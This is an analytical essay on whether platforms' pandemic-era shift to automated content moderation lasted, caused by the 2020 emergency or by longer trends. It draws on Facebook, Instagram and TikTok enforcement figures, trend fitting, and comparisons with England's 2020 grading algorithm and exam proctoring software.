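Outsourcing makes it easy for a platform to lose its reviewers. In 2020 Paul Barrett of New York University told Scripps News that about 15,000 moderators handled 3 million flagged Facebook posts a day, or 200 each. If a third of the moderators left, Facebook would need another way to decide on a million posts a day.

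Such losses can happen quickly. *How AI's Labor Supply Chains Fail Workers* (Arends, 2026) reports that the outsourcing firm Sama laid off more than 1,000 workers in Nairobi in April 2026 after Meta ended a contract. One worker said that Meta had emptied their work queues two months earlier, on the night a Swedish newspaper published an exposé of Meta's smart glasses. These workers trained AI systems and did not moderate posts, but many moderators work under similar contracts. Platforms can also hire again through outsourcing firms, but new reviewers have to learn the rules, and some languages have few qualified reviewers.

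This pressure seems to have been weak in 2020, when Facebook kept paying its contractors. It was probably much stronger by 2026, because the staff cuts that Harrison Dupré describes would make human review more expensive to restore.

A higher number of removals can become normal, as higher taxes did after the wars. Suppose a platform removes 1,000 posts a week when reviewers check each one, then 2,000 a week after it switches to software. To have reviewers check every removal again, it would need twice as many reviewers as before, or it would have to remove fewer posts. If it goes back to removing 1,000, it may have to explain the drop to advertisers and governments.

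The platforms' figures give little support to the idea that removals stayed high after the emergency, as spending did after the wars. YouTube's quarterly removals were back near their early 2020 level by early 2023, and Facebook's hate speech removals had returned to their 2019 level by the end of 2024. In January 2025 Meta chose to remove less.

Legal deadlines could also give platforms a reason to use software. Germany's Network Enforcement Act of 2017 gave large platforms 24 hours to remove manifestly unlawful posts after a complaint. Since June 2022, an EU regulation has given platforms one hour to remove terrorist content after an order from an authority. To meet such deadlines with people alone, a platform needs staff at all hours, in many languages. But the German law is older than the pandemic, and an EU order concerns content that an official has already judged, so a platform can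 obey it without leaving any decision to software. Meta gave speed as one reason for its changes in 2026, which is consistent with legal pressure but isn't evidence of it, since quick removal also helps against scams.

### The harm to moderators

The strongest argument for keeping automation may be that human review harms moderators. Gerrard cites a decade of research that found post-traumatic stress disorder among them. Facebook's $52 million settlement with moderators in May 2020 came two months after the switch to software, so it does not explain the switch, but it gave the company a financial reason not to return fully to human review.

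A settlement is a single payment, but a company that expects more claims has to count them as a cost of human review. Suppose claims and counselling add 1 a year to the 10 in the example. Automation then saves 2 a year, or 6 over three years, which is more than the changeover cost of 5, so the company would automate even without a crisis.

Improving reviewers' jobs can also increase the savings from automation. Barrett wanted platforms to stop outsourcing moderation and to give reviewers the same pay and benefits as their own employees. If that raised the cost of human review from 10 to 12, automation would save 3 a year. The reform could therefore give a company more reason to replace reviewers, unless the better-paid reviewers also made far fewer mistakes.

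In *Meta Insiders Concerned Over A.I. Content Moderation Push*, Heer (2026) quotes Charles Arthur's comment that people object when moderators are traumatized, but also object to the loss of jobs and accountability when AI does the work. Heer agrees that both methods have serious problems, but holds Meta responsible for building platforms too large to manage well.

Matching software can greatly reduce how often moderators see the same disturbing material. It does not end the harm to them, because people still have to label disturbing posts to train the software. The benefit is clearest for known images and videos. It is a weak reason to automate decisions about sarcastic posts or political arguments, which seldom traumatize moderators.

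### Pressures to bring people back

Some errors are embarrassing enough to push a platform towards human review. Barrett described how software that Facebook had tuned to catch pandemic profiteers removed posts by volunteers sewing masks for emergency workers.

Most moderation errors are less visible than the wrongful removal of a major newspaper's article, which reporters ask about within hours. When software wrongly removes a joke in Maltese, perhaps only the author notices. A platform that responds mainly to publicity will therefore fix some mistakes quickly and leave many others uncorrected.

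Complaints matter more when they come from people the platform needs. YouTube expected more appeals in 2020 and assigned extra resources to deciding them quickly. It depends on creators for its videos, and creators can lose income when a video is removed. Users without a large audience have less influence. Even if a Facebook user gets the company's attention, the company may only restore a single post and leave the software unchanged.

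Political pressure does not always favour human review. A company accused of removing too much can raise its thresholds without hiring anyone, as Meta did in 2025, among other changes. Automation may also help a company avoid blame. According to *Meta insiders warn AI moderation push risks sweeping political consequences* (2026), a summary of Guardian reporting, some staff suggested that opaque AI systems can obscure contentious decisions. Monitoring groups had reported surges in account restrictions around political events in Brazil, Turkey, the EU and the United States. Meta denied political bias, and a surge around an election could also reflect more posts and user reports.

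Laws that require human involvement in moderation make full automation more expensive. The EU's rule on complaints is the clearest case, although it still lets software make the first decision. Suppose complying adds 1.5 a year to automation's cost of 9 in the example. Automation then costs 10.5 a year, which is 0.5 more than human review. A company that has already automated would have to pay 4 to switch back and would save only 1.5 over three years, so it stays automated and pays for the extra staff.

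The software also needs reviewers' decisions to keep up with users who change their wording to avoid detection. Gerrard's example is "#proana", a tag for posts promoting anorexia, which can become "#proanaaa" after a platform restricts it. She worried that such code words would change during the pandemic while fewer people were there to notice.

If nobody reviews posts, the annual cost of errors in the example might rise from 2 to 5, and the company would go back to human review. Suppose instead that a small team labels new examples for 0.5 a year, which keeps the cost of errors at 2. Automation then costs 9.5, still less than human review, so the company keeps enough reviewers to maintain the software, which continues to make most of the decisions.

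## Whether the pandemic caused the shift

Platforms automate far more of their moderation in 2026 than they did in 2019. The difficulty of switching back, lost contracts and new habits could all have kept the emergency arrangement going, but that does not prove they did. Showing that the pandemic caused the increase also requires an estimate of how much platforms would have automated without it.

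### Three readings

EFF comes closest to describing a ratchet. In April 2020 it warned that crisis measures often persist. In July 2026 it wrote that the warning had "proved prescient" and that automation was now "a permanent feature" of how platforms govern speech. Its best argument is the sequence of events. In EFF's account, platforms had long used automation within fairly narrow limits before 2020. Then they lost their reviewers just as social media use and misinformation surged, and never put in place most of the safeguards civil society had asked for.

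EFF is right that automation lasted. To be a ratchet in the strict sense, the shift must also be one that would not have happened without the crisis, and EFF does not try to show that. EFF's own account of the history includes Facebook's use of AI against extremist content in 2017. EFF accepts that software can spare moderators some disturbing work. It now asks under what conditions companies should use automation, and does not ask them to reverse the shift.

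On Facebook's August 2020 press call, Rosen said the company had "expedited some work which was already underway", which supports the view that the pandemic accelerated the shift. In an account Facebook (2021) published six months later, its chief technology officer called that year's progress in detection "evolutionary" and credited better training data and models. He had an interest in crediting his engineers, but the work he described had begun before the pandemic.

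The third interpretation is that 2020 was a temporary disruption and a separate wave of automation came later. YouTube brought reviewers back within months, and Meta began deploying language models on a large scale years later, for reasons unrelated to the virus.

These readings predict different things for the years after reviewers returned. Suppose software alone decided 20% of removals in 2019, the share was growing by 4 percentage points a year, and the emergency pushed it to 40% in 2020.

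| Year | Old trend | Ratchet | Acceleration | Temporary disturbance, then a later wave |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 20% | 20% | 20% | 20% |
| 2020 | 24% | 40% | 40% | 40% |
| 2021 | 28% | 44% | 40% | 28% |
| 2024 | 40% | 56% | 40% | 40% |
| 2026 | 48% | 64% | 48% | 64% |

If the pandemic acted as a ratchet, the share jumps to a higher level and then keeps rising at its old rate. If it accelerated growth that would have happened anyway, the share stays flat after the jump until the old trend catches up, which takes four years here. If the disturbance was temporary, the share falls back to the old trend and later rises steeply for some other reason.

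The ratchet and later-wave explanations both give a figure of 64% for 2026, so a high figure today does not help us choose between them. Figures from the years just after the reviewers returned would be much more useful.

### Facebook's hate speech rate

Facebook's proactive rate for hate speech is one of the few measures with a long quarterly record from before the pandemic. It rose from 24% at the end of 2017 to 80.5% at the end of 2019, or about 7 percentage points a quarter. At that pace it would have reached 95% in April to June 2020, which is the rate Facebook reported. On this calculation, the pandemic made no difference to the rate.

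But a straight line would pass 100% one quarter later, which is impossible. A logistic curve suits a percentage better because it flattens as it approaches 100%. Drawn through the same two points, it gives 89% for the second quarter of 2020 and 94% for the fourth. Facebook reported 95% and 97%, so the rate reached those levels two to three quarters earlier than the curve predicts.

Both calculations use only two of the nine quarters before the pandemic. Facebook's *Hate Speech* (2020) charts them all: 23.6%, 38.0%, 52.9%, 51.9%, 58.8%, 68.7%, 71.1%, 80.6% and 80.9%. Let p be the rate as a fraction and t the number of quarters since the end of 2017. Fitting a logistic curve to all nine by least squares, on the log-odds scale, gives:

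**ln(p / (1 − p)) = −0.851 + 0.308t**

For April to June 2020, t is 10, so the right-hand side is 2.23, which converts to a rate of 90.3%. The table compares the rates Facebook later reported with this curve and with a straight line fitted to the same nine quarters. The 97% for early 2021 comes from Facebook's *Progress on Hate Speech* (2021).

| Quarter | Reported | Straight line | Logistic curve | Quarters ahead of the curve |
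|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jan–Mar 2020 | 89.3% | 92.7% | 87.2% | 0.6 |
| Apr–Jun 2020 | 94.8% | 99.5% | 90.3% | 2.2 |
| Jul–Sep 2020 | 94.7% | 106.4% | 92.7% | 1.1 |
| Oct–Dec 2020 | 97% | 113.2% | 94.5% | about 2 |
| Jan–Mar 2021 | 97% | 120.0% | 95.9% | about 1 |

With every quarter included, the straight line predicts almost 100% rather than the actual 95%, so by that standard Facebook fell behind during the pandemic. The simpler calculation closely matched the 95% because of the end points chosen.

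The logistic result depends less on which quarters are used to fit the trend. The forecast for April to June 2020 rises to 91% if January to March is counted as a normal quarter, since the reviewers left only in its last two weeks. It falls to 88% if the first two quarters of the series, when the rate rose fastest, are left out. Facebook was still about 4 to 7 points above its trend.

That lead is not much larger than chance could produce. Given how much the nine quarters scatter around the curve, a 95% prediction interval for April to June 2020 runs from about 83% to 94.6%. The reported 94.8% is just above that range, and the other four quarters in the table fall within their own intervals.

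Facebook's revisions to its figures are another reason for caution. Facebook's *An Update on How We Are Doing At Enforcing Our Community Standards* (2019) put the rate for the first quarter of 2019 at 65%, which the company later raised to 68.7%. That correction is nearly as large as the 4.5-point gap between the curve and the reported figure for spring 2020. Most revisions were smaller. For example, Facebook first published a rate of 88.8% for early 2020, according to AdExchanger's *The Amount of Hate Speech Facebook Found on Its Platform Doubled*, and later raised it by half a point.

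If the lead is real, it fits acceleration best, because Facebook reached 95% about half a year early and the lead did not grow afterwards. But a ratchet would have produced almost the same figures.

### Why this rate cannot settle the matter

A rate of 95% can rise by only 5 more points. The fitted curve reaches 97% by April to June 2021 without any pandemic effect, so from then on every interpretation predicts a rate close to 100%. Because reviewers were still returning to offices in 2020 and 2021, the interpretations' predictions become too similar to tell apart at about the time the test should begin.

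Small errors also matter more when the proactive rate is near 100%. If the true rate at the end of 2020 was 96% rather than 97%, Facebook's lead shrinks from about two quarters to one. In the middle of the range, a one-point error would change the lead by only about an eighth of a quarter. This problem is not unique to hate speech, since *Community Standards Enforcement Report, Second Quarter 2021* (Rosen, 2021) reported proactive rates above 90% for many kinds of violation.

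None of the readings predicts the later fall in the proactive rate, which came as Meta's software was apparently improving. VOI's *Hate Speech, Harassment, and Violence Content on Facebook Declines in Q3 2022* reports a drop from 95.6% to 90.2% in a single quarter, when the fitted curve would have been above 99%. Hate speech actions fell from 13.5 million to 10.6 million in the same quarter, which Meta's *Integrity and Transparency Reports, Third Quarter 2022* (2022) attributes to more accurate AI that was less likely to mistake jokes between friends for abuse. Multiplying the rates by the counts shows that the number of items Meta found first fell by about 3.3 million, while the number users reported first rose by about 0.4 million.

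Proactive rates after that quarter are not comparable with earlier ones because Meta changed the calculation twice. Rosen (2023) announced the first change in *Integrity and Transparency Reports, Fourth Quarter 2022*, and Meta announced the second in *Integrity Reports, Third Quarter 2023* (2023). Until the second change, if a user reported a post, Meta also counted the comments under it as reported by users. If Meta removed one reported post and nine comments that its software had found under it, the proactive rate for those ten items would have been 0% under the old method and 90% under the new one.

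The larger problem is that the proactive rate measures only detection, while the readings are about delegation, meaning how often software decides without a person.

### Measures with more room to move

Instagram's proactive rate for hate speech started far below 100% and changed much more abruptly than Facebook's. It rose from 42.9% at the end of 2019 to 44.6% in the first quarter of 2020, then to 84.9% in the second. Two quarters are too few to establish a trend, but the first two gave no sign of a 40-point rise. Facebook already had software that found most hate speech on its main platform, so it may have rushed to extend that software to Instagram because it was short of reviewers, or it may have already planned to do so that spring. The company did not say when it had scheduled the change.

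By contrast, the proactive rate for bullying on Facebook fell from 16% in the first quarter of 2020 to 13% in the second, when the most reviewers were away. It rose steeply only after most of them were working again. This timing favours the chief technology officer's explanation, that the rise came from steady engineering, over any effect of the emergency.

TikTok comes closer to measuring delegation because it counted automatic removals as early as 2020. TikTok's *Rapport over de handhaving van de Communityrichtlijnen*, the Dutch edition of its enforcement report, states that the company relied more on automatic removal "as a result of the coronavirus pandemic" in markets such as India, Brazil and Pakistan. The table compares that count with the 104.5 million videos TikTok removed in the same half-year, and adds Sato's figures for 2022 and IT-Online's figures for two recent quarters.

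| Period | Videos removed | Removed automatically | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jan–Jun 2020 | 104.5 million | 10.7 million | 10% |
| Apr–Jun 2022 | 113 million | 48 million | 42% |
| Oct–Dec 2025 | 175.3 million | 152.6 million | 87% |
| Jan–Mar 2026 | 184.0 million | 178.0 million | 97% |

TikTok's *Community Guidelines Enforcement Report* for the second half of 2020 lists 8.3 million automatic removals, which it still describes as "due to the pandemic". India, which had accounted for more than a third of all removals, banned the app at the end of June, so the fall from 10.7 million does not necessarily mean that reviewers had returned.

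The automated share of TikTok's video removals rose by about 15 points a year between 2020 and 2022, and by about 13 points a year from then until late 2025. Most of the increase came after 2020, and by 2022 the share was four times as high as during the emergency, so the change looks like neither a temporary disruption nor a single lasting jump. At most, the pandemic gave TikTok a reason to start removing videos automatically in a few countries, and the company then kept extending the practice, though even that is uncertain without a count for 2019.

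TikTok's 2020 and 2026 figures may also count different things. The 2020 figure covers videos "flagged and removed automatically", while the 2026 figure covers videos taken down "using automated detection technologies", which might include some whose removal a person confirmed. The jump from 87% to 97% in one quarter could come from a change in what TikTok counts. The high share is still credible, because TikTok's EU reports give similar shares for decisions made without human review.

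### What returned and what stayed

YouTube's reviewers came back, its quarterly removal totals returned to earlier levels, and Facebook eventually restored appeals. But Facebook's single ranked queue lasted. Facebook's *Measuring Our Progress Combating Hate Speech* (2020) still described AI deciding which posts reviewers saw first, eight months after the switch, and the company never announced a return to the old system. Since Facebook was already working on the queue before March, it is the best single example of the pandemic accelerating a change.

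Meta's cutback in January 2025 complicates any test that uses later figures. The company stopped looking for many lesser violations at a time when American conservatives were accusing it of censorship, and it had not run short of reviewers. A ratchet should resist reversal, but Meta gave up a large part of its automated enforcement within weeks of changing its priorities. SMEX, a Lebanese digital rights group, argued that the figures for early 2025 probably don't reflect what happened on Meta's platforms, because the company changed how it assessed violations such as hate speech at the same time.

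The most useful evidence would be Facebook's share of automated decisions in 2021 and 2022, but Meta did not publish it, and the EU's database opened only in September 2023. A high share at that point could mean that the pandemic caused a lasting increase, that it sped up a shift that would have happened by then anyway, or that a later increase had begun.

Meta probably has data on how many posts were removed by software and how many by people. Rosen's 2023 report mentions that the company had recently finished telling users around the world whether a person or software had removed their post. To send those notices, Meta had to record which one made each removal, so it could have counted them. But Meta was also replacing its software in those years, and by late 2023 one system that covered many rules had taken over from dozens of separate models. Even complete data might therefore show automation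 rising for reasons unrelated to the pandemic.

### The missing comparison group

No published study appears to have estimated how the 2020 switch affected later automation by comparing affected and unaffected groups. Brookings' *COVID-19 is triggering a massive experiment in algorithmic content moderation* called the switch an experiment, but an experiment needs a group that did not get the treatment, and Facebook, YouTube and Twitter all announced their changes on the same day.

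In *The "Hate Speech" Policies of Major Platforms During the COVID-19 Pandemic*, written for UNESCO, Pérez (2021) concluded that there was not enough detailed data to tell whether platforms removed more hate speech because they had changed their moderation or because people posted more of it. People may well have posted more. Pérez cites an Inter-American Development Bank study of tweets about migration in seven Latin American countries, which found that tweets expressing prejudice rose about 70%, from 17,522 in February 2020 to 29,685 in April. An algorithm sorted the tweets, so the counts are not precise, but Twitter's removals played no part in them.

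Comparing kinds of violation within one company also isn't enough to show whether the pandemic caused the shift. The Markup cites a compilation by the Center for Democracy and Technology, an American advocacy group, in which Facebook's hate speech removals rose sharply while it struggled to catch child sexual abuse material. Reviewers were missing in both areas, so their absence alone can't explain the difference.

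Researchers can use stronger study designs when they have access to moderation scores. Horta Ribeiro and colleagues compared Facebook comments with scores on either side of a threshold and found that deleting a comment reduced its author's later rule-breaking for longer than it reduced their commenting. Hiding a comment had no clear effect. The study measures how automated moderation affects users, but it can't explain why Facebook automates as much as it does.

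A similar study of 2020 could use the fact that offices closed and reopened at different times in different countries. Suppose software decided 10% of removals in each of two countries before the pandemic. In one, the review office closes and the share rises to 40%. In the other, the office stays open and the share rises to 20%, because the software is improving everywhere. The closure therefore added 20 percentage points. To test for a ratchet, researchers would check the gap again two years after the closed office reopened. If the gap was still 20 points, the closure had a lasting effect. If the second country had caught up, the closure only brought the change forward.

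The comparison could still underestimate the closure's effect, because platforms share software and staff between countries. If the closure led a company to improve its classifiers everywhere, the second country would automate more too, and the comparison would miss that part of the effect. The records that civil society groups asked platforms to keep in April 2020 would be the natural starting point for this comparison.

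### Exam grades and exam proctoring

Institutions also handed other work to software in 2020. In England, the government cancelled that summer's school exams. Ofqual, the exams regulator, asked teachers to estimate the grade each student would have achieved and to rank the students in each subject. Its algorithm predicted the spread of grades at each school from the school's recent results, adjusted for the current students' earlier attainment. It then assigned those grades to students in rank order. If the algorithm predicted no top grades for a school, the school's best student could not get one. Ofqual used the teachers' grades for very small classes.

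When A-level results came out on 13 August, about 39% of the grades were lower than the ones teachers had submitted. Students protested, and four days later the government and Ofqual let them have the teacher's grade wherever it was higher. Teachers set the grades again in 2021, without the algorithm, and exams returned in 2022.

Automated proctoring lasted longer. The software monitors students by webcam during exams at home and flags behaviour such as looking away from the screen. It existed before 2020, and many universities bought it when they closed their exam halls. The software flagged roughly a third of the candidates in California's October 2020 bar exam, and the state bar cleared most of them after people reviewed the recordings. In 2022 a federal judge ruled that Cleveland State University had violated a student's constitutional rights by having him scan his bedroom with a webcam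 before a test.

Some universities dropped the proctoring software, but others kept it after their campuses reopened. In May 2021 ProctorU, one of the vendors, stopped selling a version that relied on software alone. It said that institutions had reviewed only about 11% of the sessions the software flagged, although a person was supposed to make each decision. When a platform describes its removals as partly automated, there is a similar risk that nobody reviewed most of them.

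England reversed course quickly largely because teachers had already submitted their own grades. Hundreds of thousands of students could see on the same morning that software had marked them below their teachers' judgement, and voters could blame a minister. The main drawbacks of going back to the teachers' grades were embarrassment for the government and higher grades overall.

Students wrongly flagged by proctoring software were scattered across universities and exam dates, and each had to argue their case alone. Content moderation is more like this case. Someone whose post is removed has no human reviewer's decision to compare with the software's, and the company would have to pay for one. YouTube falls in between, because its creators noticed mistakes and complained, and it could still call on its reviewers in autumn 2020.

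Three cases are too few to separate these explanations, especially when the outcomes are already known. A simpler difference, whether each system was still needed, may matter more than any of them. England no longer needed predicted grades once students could sit exams again, but universities that kept teaching online still had exams to supervise, and platforms still had millions of flagged posts to handle every day.
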